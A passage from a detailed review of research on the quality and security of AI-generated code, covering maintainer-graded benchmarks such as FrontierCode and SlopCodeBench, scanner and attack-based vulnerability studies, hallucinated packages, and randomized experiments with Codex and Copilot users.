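The tasks were also small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025 and is several releases behind the models programmers use in December 2026. METR doesn't claim that agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study is good evidence that test scores from that period overstated how much finished work agents could do, but weak evidence of how large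 the gap is today.

### FrontierCode and its rubrics

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow, and the work has to be repeated for each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each task, they also wrote a rubric listing the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it.

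The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is meant to work out from the code what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would. The criteria cover correct behaviour, the quality of the agent's own tests, style, and whether the agent made unnecessary changes. Unit tests check some of these criteria, and rubric grading and other checking programs check the rest.

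Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would consider a reason to refuse the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets. Here is an invented rubric for the search that omitted customers with double-barrelled names, with two attempts at the task:

| Criterion | Weight | Blocker | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
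| Finds double-barrelled names | 4 | yes | met | met |
| Existing searches still work | 3 | yes | met | failed |
| Adds a test that fails on the old code | 2 | no | met | met |
| Reuses the project's own name-cleaning function | 1 | no | failed | met |
| **Score** | | | **0.9** | **0** |

Attempt B meets criteria worth 7 of the 10 points, but it breaks an existing feature, so it gets nothing.

Cognition runs each model five times on every task at each effort setting, averages the results, and publishes the score from the best setting. If five attempts at this task score 0.9, 0.9, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.56. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker, which here is 60%. The score cannot exceed the pass rate, because a failed attempt earns 0 and a passing one earns at most 1.

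In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (called Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50 (called Diamond). Claude Fable 5 then scored 29.3%, almost certainly on Diamond, because the comparison reported by The Decoder also listed Opus 4.8 at 13.4%.

Version 1.1 kept the same sets of tasks but gave zero to any run that got its answer from a source containing the solution. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, which come from 55% more projects and include security fixes and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and each task has more blockers, 43% more overall. The scores in this table are percentages from each model's best effort setting.

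| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The eight models were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but they are spread over 28 points on version 2.0, with the top two well ahead of the rest.

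The extra blockers probably explain part of the drop. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each blocker independently, it will meet all of them 60% of the time when there are ten, but the same agent will do so only 49% of the time when there are fourteen. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing every copy of a bug when the request mentions only one. The Django username bug was an example, with the faulty pattern in two separate checks.

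Scores have risen since October. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, compared with 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down. At a still lower setting, it cost $6.72 per task and scored about the same as Opus 5.5, which cost $12.82 per task despite being half the price per token.

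### How far to trust the grades

Neither METR's study nor FrontierCode shows how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but split the patches between them at random, so they never judged the same one. Its best clue is the 68%, which shows that current maintainers often disagreed with decisions their projects had already made. A FrontierCode rubric records what one maintainer wants after several rounds of discussion with Cognition's staff, and another maintainer of the same project might choose different blockers.

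FrontierCode's standard also appears to be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says this is because its reviews often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security hole that it reported to the maintainers. A low score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would have rejected the code in an ordinary review. Unlike METR, Cognition doesn't divide its scores by a human acceptance rate, so their percentages aren't comparable.

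The rubric grading is another source of error. Running the code can't show whether a change follows a project's style, so someone has to judge it. Five attempts at 150 tasks make 750 solutions for each effort setting of each model, far too many for maintainers to read, so a language model practically has to do the judging. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. If the grader wrongly fails a good solution on 2% of blockers, and a task has ten, about 18% of the solutions that deserve full marks will get zero. A grader that is too lenient on one blocker gives most of the points to code that a maintainer would refuse.

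Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric grading is subjective. They tried to break their graders, calibrated them, and had a researcher review every task. They say these steps gave FrontierCode an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that the grader accepts) than SWE-Bench Pro. Later in the announcement, they describe the 81% as a reduction in both false positives and false negatives compared with "other leading benchmarks". The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and Pro is a weak comparison because many of its tasks turned out to be faulty. A direct test would compare the model's verdicts with those of maintainers on the same code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) does something similar for AI code reviewers, measuring them against the feedback that people gave on pull requests.

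Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since its own coding models compete on the benchmark. Its SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth in the table when the new version came out, which is somewhat reassuring, but its successor, SWE-2.1, then came close to GPT-6 Astra. A company that decides what counts as good code can train its models to write that kind of code without seeing the tasks or meaning to cheat. This would fit with SWE-2.1 beating Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0 but not on Terminal-Bench 4.1. It would also be a sensible way to train a coding agent if the maintainers' criteria are good.

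Independent checks are still limited. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's data. Anthropic's launch comparison gives GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, the same figure as Cognition's, so it is probably the same result. Artificial Analysis independently runs 132 tasks from version 2.0, which tests whether the scores can be reproduced but doesn't test the rubrics, which are still Cognition's.

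Small differences in the scores mean little. If a model's average scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible when many of them are zero, the standard error over 132 tasks is about three points. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra in the October table is smaller than that, at 2.7 points.

### Quality that a program can measure

Code quality also affects how hard the next change will be, which a single review or rubric cannot show directly. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent writes a program for the first stage, then has to extend its own code at every later stage without any record of its earlier conversation.

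One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, later stages add more powerful kinds of search and automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose its internal design. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have a lot to rewrite in later stages.

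Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either copies of other lines in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a function, which grows by one with each simple `if` or loop. Each function has a mass,

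mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. If the agent puts every new feature into the big function, erosion rises even when all the tests pass.

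Fifteen models attempted the problems, each in its own developer's harness where possible. None passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8% of stages fully correct. That measure is strict, because a mistake at the second stage can also make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only what the instructions state outright, on 66.8% of stages.

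Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it got worse faster. Asking the agents for better code cut initial verbosity by up to about a third, but it did not slow the later decline, and it raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average.

The comparison with human projects has two weaknesses. Orlanski and colleagues took some of their 137 patterns from wordy code they had seen agents write and from complaints on social media, so the list probably catches AI models' bad habits more often than people's. The human projects also had reviewers, while no one reviewed the agents' code between stages. The rise within each run is stronger evidence, because it is measured against the agent's own earlier code.

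It is also unclear whether maintainers would reject code because it scores badly on these measures. METR's maintainers rated GPT-5 well below the Claude models on quality. In SlopCodeBench, however, the later GPT-5.5 scored better than Claude Opus 4.7, with an erosion of 0.49 against 0.76 and a verbosity of 0.32 against 0.48. OpenAI's models may have improved, since GPT-5.2 Codex had an erosion of 0.73. But maintainers may also object to things that neither formula counts, such as a name that doesn't fit the rest of the project or a change that nobody asked for.

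## Laboratory studies of defects and vulnerabilities in generated code

In most studies of faults in generated code, researchers give models a fixed list of tasks and identify what is wrong with the answers. Models are easy to compare because they all get the same tasks. But these experiments leave out the programmer, who might catch a flaw or be too confident to look for one, and they can't show how many flaws reach software that people use.

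### Common mistakes

A model asked to write `latest_order(orders)`, a function that returns a customer's most recent order, might return the largest order instead of the newest, or crash for a customer with no orders. It might also call a helper function that doesn't exist, or read the date from `order.timestamp` when the project calls that field `order.created_at`.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) summarises several studies that classify such mistakes. Tambon and colleagues' categories include all four, as misinterpretation, missing corner case, hallucinated object and wrong attribute. The last two crash the function as soon as it runs, so a coding agent that runs its own code will usually notice them. The first two can go undetected in testing, for example when the newest order in the test data is also the largest.

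Dou and colleagues found that functional bugs, in which the code runs but does the wrong thing, were the most common kind on several benchmarks. Jesse and colleagues found that bugs confined to a single statement can be as statistically likely as their fixes. In those cases, training a model only to predict the next token does little to make it more likely to produce the correct version.

Each of these classifications comes from particular models, tasks and languages, so their percentages can't be combined. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that results for correctness, security and maintainability varied among them, with both improvements and new risks.

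### Packages that don't exist

A hallucinated package can be a security problem. Packages are bundles of code that programmers install from public registries, and anyone can publish one to the main registries for Python (PyPI) and JavaScript (npm) under any name that isn't taken. If models often recommend a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

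Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist. The models invented more than 200,000 different names. Because an attacker needs names that recur, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

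Those models are at least two years old, and the rates for current ones are probably lower. But the attack can work even at a low rate, because one recurring name is enough if many people use the same model. Coding agents reduce the risk while the name is unclaimed, since an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and looks for another solution. Once an attacker has claimed the name, agents increase the risk, because the installation succeeds and the agent's code may pass all its tests if the package also does its advertised job. A company can guard against this by letting agents install packages only from an approved list.

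### The same functions, written by people and by models

In September 2026 Improta and colleagues published a comparison of human and AI code based on 787,562 functions from about 34,000 GitHub projects. The models received each function's first line and a description by its original programmer, and wrote the rest. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder, and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). All are much weaker than the models programmers use in December 2026.

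The researchers inspected the code without running it, using a standard static analysis tool for each language and, for security flaws, a scanner called Semgrep. The table shows the percentage of functions with at least one warning.

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Java, defects | 34.3 | 35.3 | 69.9 | 27.2 |
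| C, defects | 45.9 | 42.4 | 49.3 | 46.0 |
| Python, security | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Java, security | 3.0 | 8.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| C, security | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

Improta and colleagues write that AI code has substantially more defects than human code in Python and Java, but their totals support this only for Qwen in Python and DeepSeek in Java. The other models' code had fewer defects in total than the human code.

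Their finding that people and models make different kinds of mistakes is much better supported. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python are for using parts of an object that its author marked as internal, which open-source programmers often do on purpose. Human Java drew many warnings about complicated control flow. In Python, the most common fault of all three models was accepting an input and never using it. Qwen did this about 213,000 times, compared with 27,000 for the human programmers. In C, all three models also did it more often than people did.

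Because the prompt fixed the inputs, an unused input often means that the model left out part of the task. The models' functions were about half as long as the human-written ones, which Improta and colleagues attribute to missing input checks and missing handling of errors and edge cases. The prompts may have contributed, because a short description rarely mentions every special case and the models couldn't see the rest of the project.

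In Java, DeepSeek's code had by far the most security warnings, 62% of them for writing sensitive information to log files or leaving debugging code in place. In C, the human-written code had the most high-severity warnings, 13,565 compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss. Most of these were for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved.

The models' C code had fewer high-severity warnings than the human code largely because there was less of it. The human C code had about 1.8 of these warnings per thousand lines, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Qwen's total is also too low because 16% of its C answers were empty or malformed, and the scanner can't find flaws in those.

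Improta and colleagues then tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 especially difficult tasks. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about 79% as long in C. Its code had about as many defects as the human code, but 30.2% of its functions had security warnings, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clearest in Python, where the rates were 28.0% for the model and 15.5% for the human programmers.

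The choice of tasks makes that comparison somewhat unfair. The researchers picked tasks on which code from at least two of the older models had triggered several warnings of the same kind, but they didn't require the human programmers to have struggled with those tasks. If AI models tend to make the same mistakes, such tasks will make any new model look worse than people. The result is good evidence that newer models still make some of those mistakes, but not that Opus 4.8 generally writes less secure code than people do.

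### Tasks that invite a flaw

Security researchers usually test models on tasks that are easy to get wrong. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios covering 18 types of flaw from the CWE catalogue, and about 40% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 replication that found flaws in about 27% of Copilot's code.

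The 40% figure applies only to situations in which one natural way to finish the program was insecure, though it is often quoted as if it covered everything Copilot wrote. Most later studies use the same kind of task but differ in how they check for flaws. Some scan the code, some attack the running program, and some try to prove mathematically that an attack exists.

### Scanning the code

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has tested models repeatedly since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. Veracode's scanner then inspects the result.

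Two of the flaw types are SQL injection, as in the earlier customer search, and weak encryption. The third is cross-site scripting, in which a website puts a visitor's text on a page without neutralising it, so any script hidden in the text runs in other visitors' browsers. The fourth is log injection, in which a program copies a user's text into its log, letting an attacker add a line break and forge an entry.

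The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without the flaw. The 2025 figures by flaw type come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. The first overall figure comes from Constantin (2026), *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, and the rest come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

| | 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
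|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 85.6 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 80.4 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 12 | 12 | 12.6 |
| **Overall average** | **55** | **56** | **62** |

The overall pass rate rose by six points between July and October, but it is hard to say how much safer the models' code became. The spring design has the same number of tasks for each of the four types of flaw, so the first four rows should average to the last. Vonk noticed that the October rows average only about 50%. The earlier figures have the same problem, with rows averaging about 48% and 49%, so the average by flaw type rose by only about one point from July to October.

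The July breakdown by model size is also inconsistent with the overall average. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives averages of 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones, and no weighting of those can produce 56%. The breakdowns may include older models that the overall average leaves out, which would hide some of the newest models' progress. But Veracode hasn't published its weighting, as Vonk points out. It also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the increase could come from the choice of models.

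In October Veracode (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had set a record of 73%, up from 68%. But its July infographic listed the previous year's leader at 72%. The benchmark has 80 tasks, so a one-point lead amounts to less than one task.

The differences between types of flaw are much larger than any of these changes. A model can avoid most cross-site scripting by using a safe function that works the same way everywhere, and Vonk suggests that newer models do this more often because they have seen it in recent code. Log injection has no such standard remedy, so a programmer has to follow user input through the program to see whether it reaches a log without being sanitized.

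A scanner that analyzes only one function can't determine where the logged text comes from, so some of the 87% of answers that fail on log injection may be harmless in a real program.

Scanners also miss flaws. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven older models on 81 Python tasks designed to invite 12 types of flaw. CodeQL, a widely used scanner from GitHub, found no instances of six of the types, three of which its rules didn't cover. The researchers filled this gap by using GPT-4o to look for those six types, but GPT-4o was also one of the models being tested, so it was judging some of its own code.

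CodeQL did well on flaws it had rules for. In one task, the models had to write a web page that displays the image named in the URL. Gemini's code opened whatever file the visitor named, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` could return the server's list of user accounts. IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks paths outside the image folder. CodeQL correctly flagged only Gemini's version.

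### Attacking the running program

A more direct test is to run the program and attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asks models to write the back end of a web service, the part that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 services with each of 14 sets of programming tools. The benchmark tests each service with normal requests, then with attacks written by security experts. The best model in the original study wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded against roughly half of each model's correct programs.

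This approach produces fewer false alarms because a successful attack shows that the flaw can do harm, at least in the test environment. It can still miss flaws, since a program that withstands the attacks tried may be vulnerable to others.

SusVibes, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), tests whether agents working on existing projects write code that is both working and secure. Its 200 tasks are feature requests that human programmers had originally implemented with a security flaw. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5%. Human programmers did no better on these tasks, because the benchmark includes only requests they had implemented insecurely.

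Both benchmarks count an answer as a success only if it works and is safe, which prevents a model from earning credit for a harmless program that does nothing. A July 2026 study funded by Checkmarx, another company that sells code scanners, reported its results the same way. Between 83% and 95% of the models' answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and were free of the flaw the task was designed to invite.

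Suppose 90% of a model's answers work and 30% both work and are safe. Then 60% work but contain the flaw, and 10% don't work. A programmer will probably notice the answers that don't work and throw them away. The chance that a working answer is safe, 30/90 or one in three, is therefore the more useful figure for somebody who has just watched the code pass its tests.

### Proving that an attack exists

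In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 security-sensitive tasks each. Their tool, COBALT, first searches the generated code for suspicious patterns. Where it can, it then expresses the suspected vulnerability as a formula and uses Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, to look for an input that triggers it.

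All seven models wrote C code like this, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes, so the program multiplies `n` by four to get the size. If the computer stores the size as a 32-bit number, any value above 4,294,967,295 wraps around and starts again from zero. COBALT uses Z3 to check whether some `n` makes the product smaller than `n` itself, and Z3 finds 1,073,741,825. Four times that is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and may try to store more than a billion numbers in them. Checking that `n` isn't too large before multiplying prevents this.

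COBALT found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 answers. Blain and Noiseux describe 1,055 as formally proven, about 30% of all answers. The other flagged answers matched a suspicious pattern without a proof, so those results are much like an ordinary scanner's warnings.

The solver proves that a dangerous input exists only under the formula's assumptions. In the example, the formula assumes 32-bit sizes. Most servers and laptops now use 64-bit sizes, and on those machines the same `n` simply produces a request for about 4 GB of memory. An attacker also has to be able to choose `n`, and a single function can't show whether that is possible. Blain and Noiseux therefore go too far in treating the solver's result as proof that an attacker could exploit the program.

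They also tried attacks on seven of the findings, and six succeeded, including an SQL injection that extracted every record from a test database. The seventh failed because Python 3.12 blocked it. These results show that some of the 1,055 findings are real, but not what share are, because the seven were hand-picked.

Blain and Noiseux compared COBALT with six other tools on an earlier set of 250 answers. COBALT had proofs for 90, and the other tools caught only two. The researchers consider this a serious gap in the industry's tools, but the other tools may be working as intended. CodeQL's rules for this flaw look for a path from an attacker's input to the multiplication, and an isolated function often contains no such path. A tool that warned about every unchecked multiplication would give too many warnings to be usable in a large C project.

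### Why the rates differ

The studies' headline figures range from a few per cent to more than 80%:

| Study | Tasks | How it finds flaws | Answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | ordinary functions from GitHub | scanner | 6–20% of all answers |
| Veracode, October 2026 | 80 functions that invite a flaw | scanner | 38% of all answers |
| Blain and Noiseux | 500 security-sensitive requests | patterns and solver | 56% of all answers, 30% with a proof |
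| BaxBench (2025) | 392 web services | attacks | about half of working answers |
| Checkmarx-funded study (July 2026) | tasks that invite a flaw | not comparable with the others | 57–75% of working answers |
| SusVibes (2025) | 200 features that people had got wrong | security tests | about 83% of working answers |

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Functions picked from ordinary projects often contain nothing worth attacking, whereas every SusVibes task is one where a human programmer has already introduced a security flaw. Studies that count security flaws only among working answers also tend to report higher rates than those that count all answers, since a broken program may contain no such flaw.

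The mix of flaws a study tests for affects its results just as much. In *Broken by Default*, the flaw rate was 87% for integer arithmetic tasks, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for passwords and logins, and 25% for encryption. Each kind had 100 tasks, so the average was 55.8%. Without the first two kinds, it would be about 42%, and the models would look safer even though they had written the same code. Similarly, a Veracode test with only SQL injection and encryption tasks would have a pass rate of about 85%.

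False alarms distort measured flaw rates most when few functions are flawed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions contain a flaw, and a scanner catches 40 of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It will flag about 88 functions, more than half of them wrongly. If 500 of the functions were flawed, the same scanner would flag 400 flawed functions and 25 safe ones. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms shouldn't affect their comparisons much, because the same scanner inspects both human and AI code, but they acknowledge an exception where a rule is triggered by one author's style.

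Security companies also have something to gain from high rates. Veracode and Checkmarx sell scanners, and Blain and Noiseux founded the firm that makes COBALT. Vonk notes that Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner is better than a top model without verification. Veracode chose the tasks, the scanner and the headline number, though its conclusion may still be right. It is reassuring that the university studies also found many flaws, since the universities had no scanner to sell.

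### Asking for safer code, training for it and reviewing it

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow, the wrapping described above. The average flaw rate on 50 tasks fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 got two points worse. Across 250 answers, a four-point change is about what chance alone would produce, so the instruction may have made no difference. The models hardly improved on memory allocation, perhaps because C programmers rarely write the overflow check in the code that models learn from.

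More specific help seems to work better, at least by some measures. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on ten risky scenarios in four languages. They compared three ways of changing the prompt with fine-tuning, which here meant further training on a small set of secure code examples. They estimate that fine-tuning outperformed the best prompting method by about 80% on average, though it costs more.

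Every method tested eliminated SQL injection. That fits Veracode's results, since the fix is one line and nearly always the same. The models were much worse at checking users' input and limiting how many requests a user can make, because the right check or limit depends on what the program is for.

Some of the fixes introduced new flaws, often in the code meant to clean up the input. For example, a filter that deletes every `<script>` from a comment turns `<scr<script>ipt>` into `<script>`. The researchers measured success with CodeQL, which doesn't test whether the revised code still works, so a model that made code safer by leaving out features would appear to have improved.

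Another approach is to repair the code after the model has written it. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite a study by Fu and colleagues in which Copilot Chat received a scanner's warnings about its code and fixed up to 55.5% of the flaws. They also cite work by Yan and colleagues, who asked models to find and fix their own flaws without a scanner, which reduced vulnerabilities by up to 28%. These are best cases from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable, but a precise warning clearly helps a model fix a flaw.

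Blain and Noiseux tested how well models review their own work by showing them 89 of their answers that COBALT had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models can identify these flaws but fail to apply that ability when they write code.

The experiment can't establish how useful the reviews are, because it included no safe code. A reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, and Mistral Large did flag all 17 programs it reviewed. A better test would mix safe programs with vulnerable ones, count the false alarms, and check whether the reviewer's fixes left the code working and safe.

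## Experiments with developers who use an assistant

Some researchers randomly assign programmers to work with or without an assistant, then compare the code the two groups write. Programmers who choose to use an assistant may already differ from those who don't, for example because they know the language less well. Random assignment spreads such differences, including unmeasured ones, roughly evenly between the groups. Larger groups make the spread more even, and most groups in these experiments had between 14 and 40 people.

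### Two experiments with Codex

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, 85% of them students, five short coding tasks in which it was easy to introduce security flaws. Thirty-three could query Codex in a separate window, and 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave a secure answer, and the percentage that gave an answer both secure and fully correct.

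| Task | Secure, with Codex | Secure, without | Secure and correct, with Codex | Secure and correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21 | 43 | 21 | 43 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12 | 29 | 6 | 21 |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36 | 50 | 24 | 43 |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

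In the folder task, Codex often produced code that checked only whether the requested path began with `/safedir`. A request for `/safedir/../passwords` passes that check but leads to a file outside the folder. People who got this right already knew about the problem or learned about it online, and people with an assistant may have searched less.

The group without Codex had only 14 people, so each person counts for about seven percentage points. The clearest result is for encryption, where 17 of the 33 people with Codex wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 times in 100 (p = 0.017). On signing, 1 of the 33 people with Codex gave a secure answer, compared with 3 of the 14 without it. The paper reports a p-value of 0.039 for this gap, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.07.

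The database result is less certain. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the Codex group and 7% of the control group left their code open to SQL injection, a significant difference. But their detailed results give 21% for the control group, or three people instead of one, and with three the difference could easily be due to chance. When they combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, access to Codex roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056. The experiment suggests that Codex made code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's phrase "significantly less secure code" implies.

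Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) came to a milder conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list program. The program keeps each item in its own piece of memory with a pointer to the next, and a pointer mistake can crash the program or let an attacker overwrite memory. Half the students had an assistant that offered short suggestions as they typed, much as Copilot did at the time. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the students' code without knowing which group had written it.

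The assisted students had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line of code. The researchers then ran a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not worse by more than a set margin. Here the margin was 10% more severe flaws per line. The assisted group stayed within it for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the tests just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06). The paper's conclusion that assistants "do not introduce new security risks" is stronger than these results support.

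The comparison also depends on how flaws are counted. The assisted students had fewer flaws per line, but they also wrote 13% more lines on average, which lowers that rate. If each of the 11 functions counts equally, the two groups had nearly the same number of severe flaws per function that compiled, 1.85 with the assistant and 1.82 without. But the assisted group got more functions to compile, 226 against 169, so its code had more severe flaws to fix in total, 443 against 306. (These are sums of the paper's counts for each function, which don't match its printed totals.)

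The two experiments probably disagree partly because their tasks differed. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depend on choosing a safe library or setting, and Codex often chose an unsafe one that a person reading the documentation might have avoided. Sandoval and colleagues' task required handling memory in C, which is hard with or without help. In their assisted group, students typed 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the suggestions were about as flawed as the students' own code. The experiments do agree on C, the one language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm to security.

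The way people used the assistant might explain the worse result in Perry and colleagues' experiment. Participants could ask for a complete answer and paste it in, while the students writing C received suggestions of at most 64 tokens. Neither experiment varied the interface, so this is a guess. A weaker model can't be the cause, because Perry and colleagues used the more capable version of Codex.

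### Professional developers using Copilot

Most participants in those experiments were students. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 professional Java developers through a freelancing site. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and another without it. The researchers varied the order and the pairing so that practice and tiredness would affect both conditions equally. They told the developers that their code would be checked for security.

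One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone succeeded, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to write a program that uses Google's login system to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 in 62 minutes without it.

None of the programs was fully secure. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it either allowed an outdated form of encryption or didn't specify a version. No program checked that the server's certificate belonged to the address the program was trying to reach, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could pose as the server. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on security. This is weak evidence that Copilot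 does no harm, because almost all the developers made the same mistakes, which left little room for a difference between the groups.

The Gmail comparison also has a selection problem, because the researchers examined security only in programs that worked or nearly worked, and without Copilot, the more experienced developers were more likely to get that far. So although developers were randomly assigned to the two groups of 22, the finishers aren't comparable. The study compares code from the stronger half of the group without Copilot to code from nearly all of the Copilot group, which could hide an improvement due to Copilot. Copilot doubled the number of working programs, all of which were insecure.

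Mousavi and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Asare and colleagues, in which 25 students and professionals did two C tasks based on real software. Copilot improved security on the more complex problem and made no significant difference on the simpler one. These results, like the others, don't support a general rule that assistants make people's code more or less secure.

### Confidence in insecure code

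On all five tasks in Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with Codex rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. On four of the tasks, a smaller share of the Codex group's answers was secure than of the other group's.

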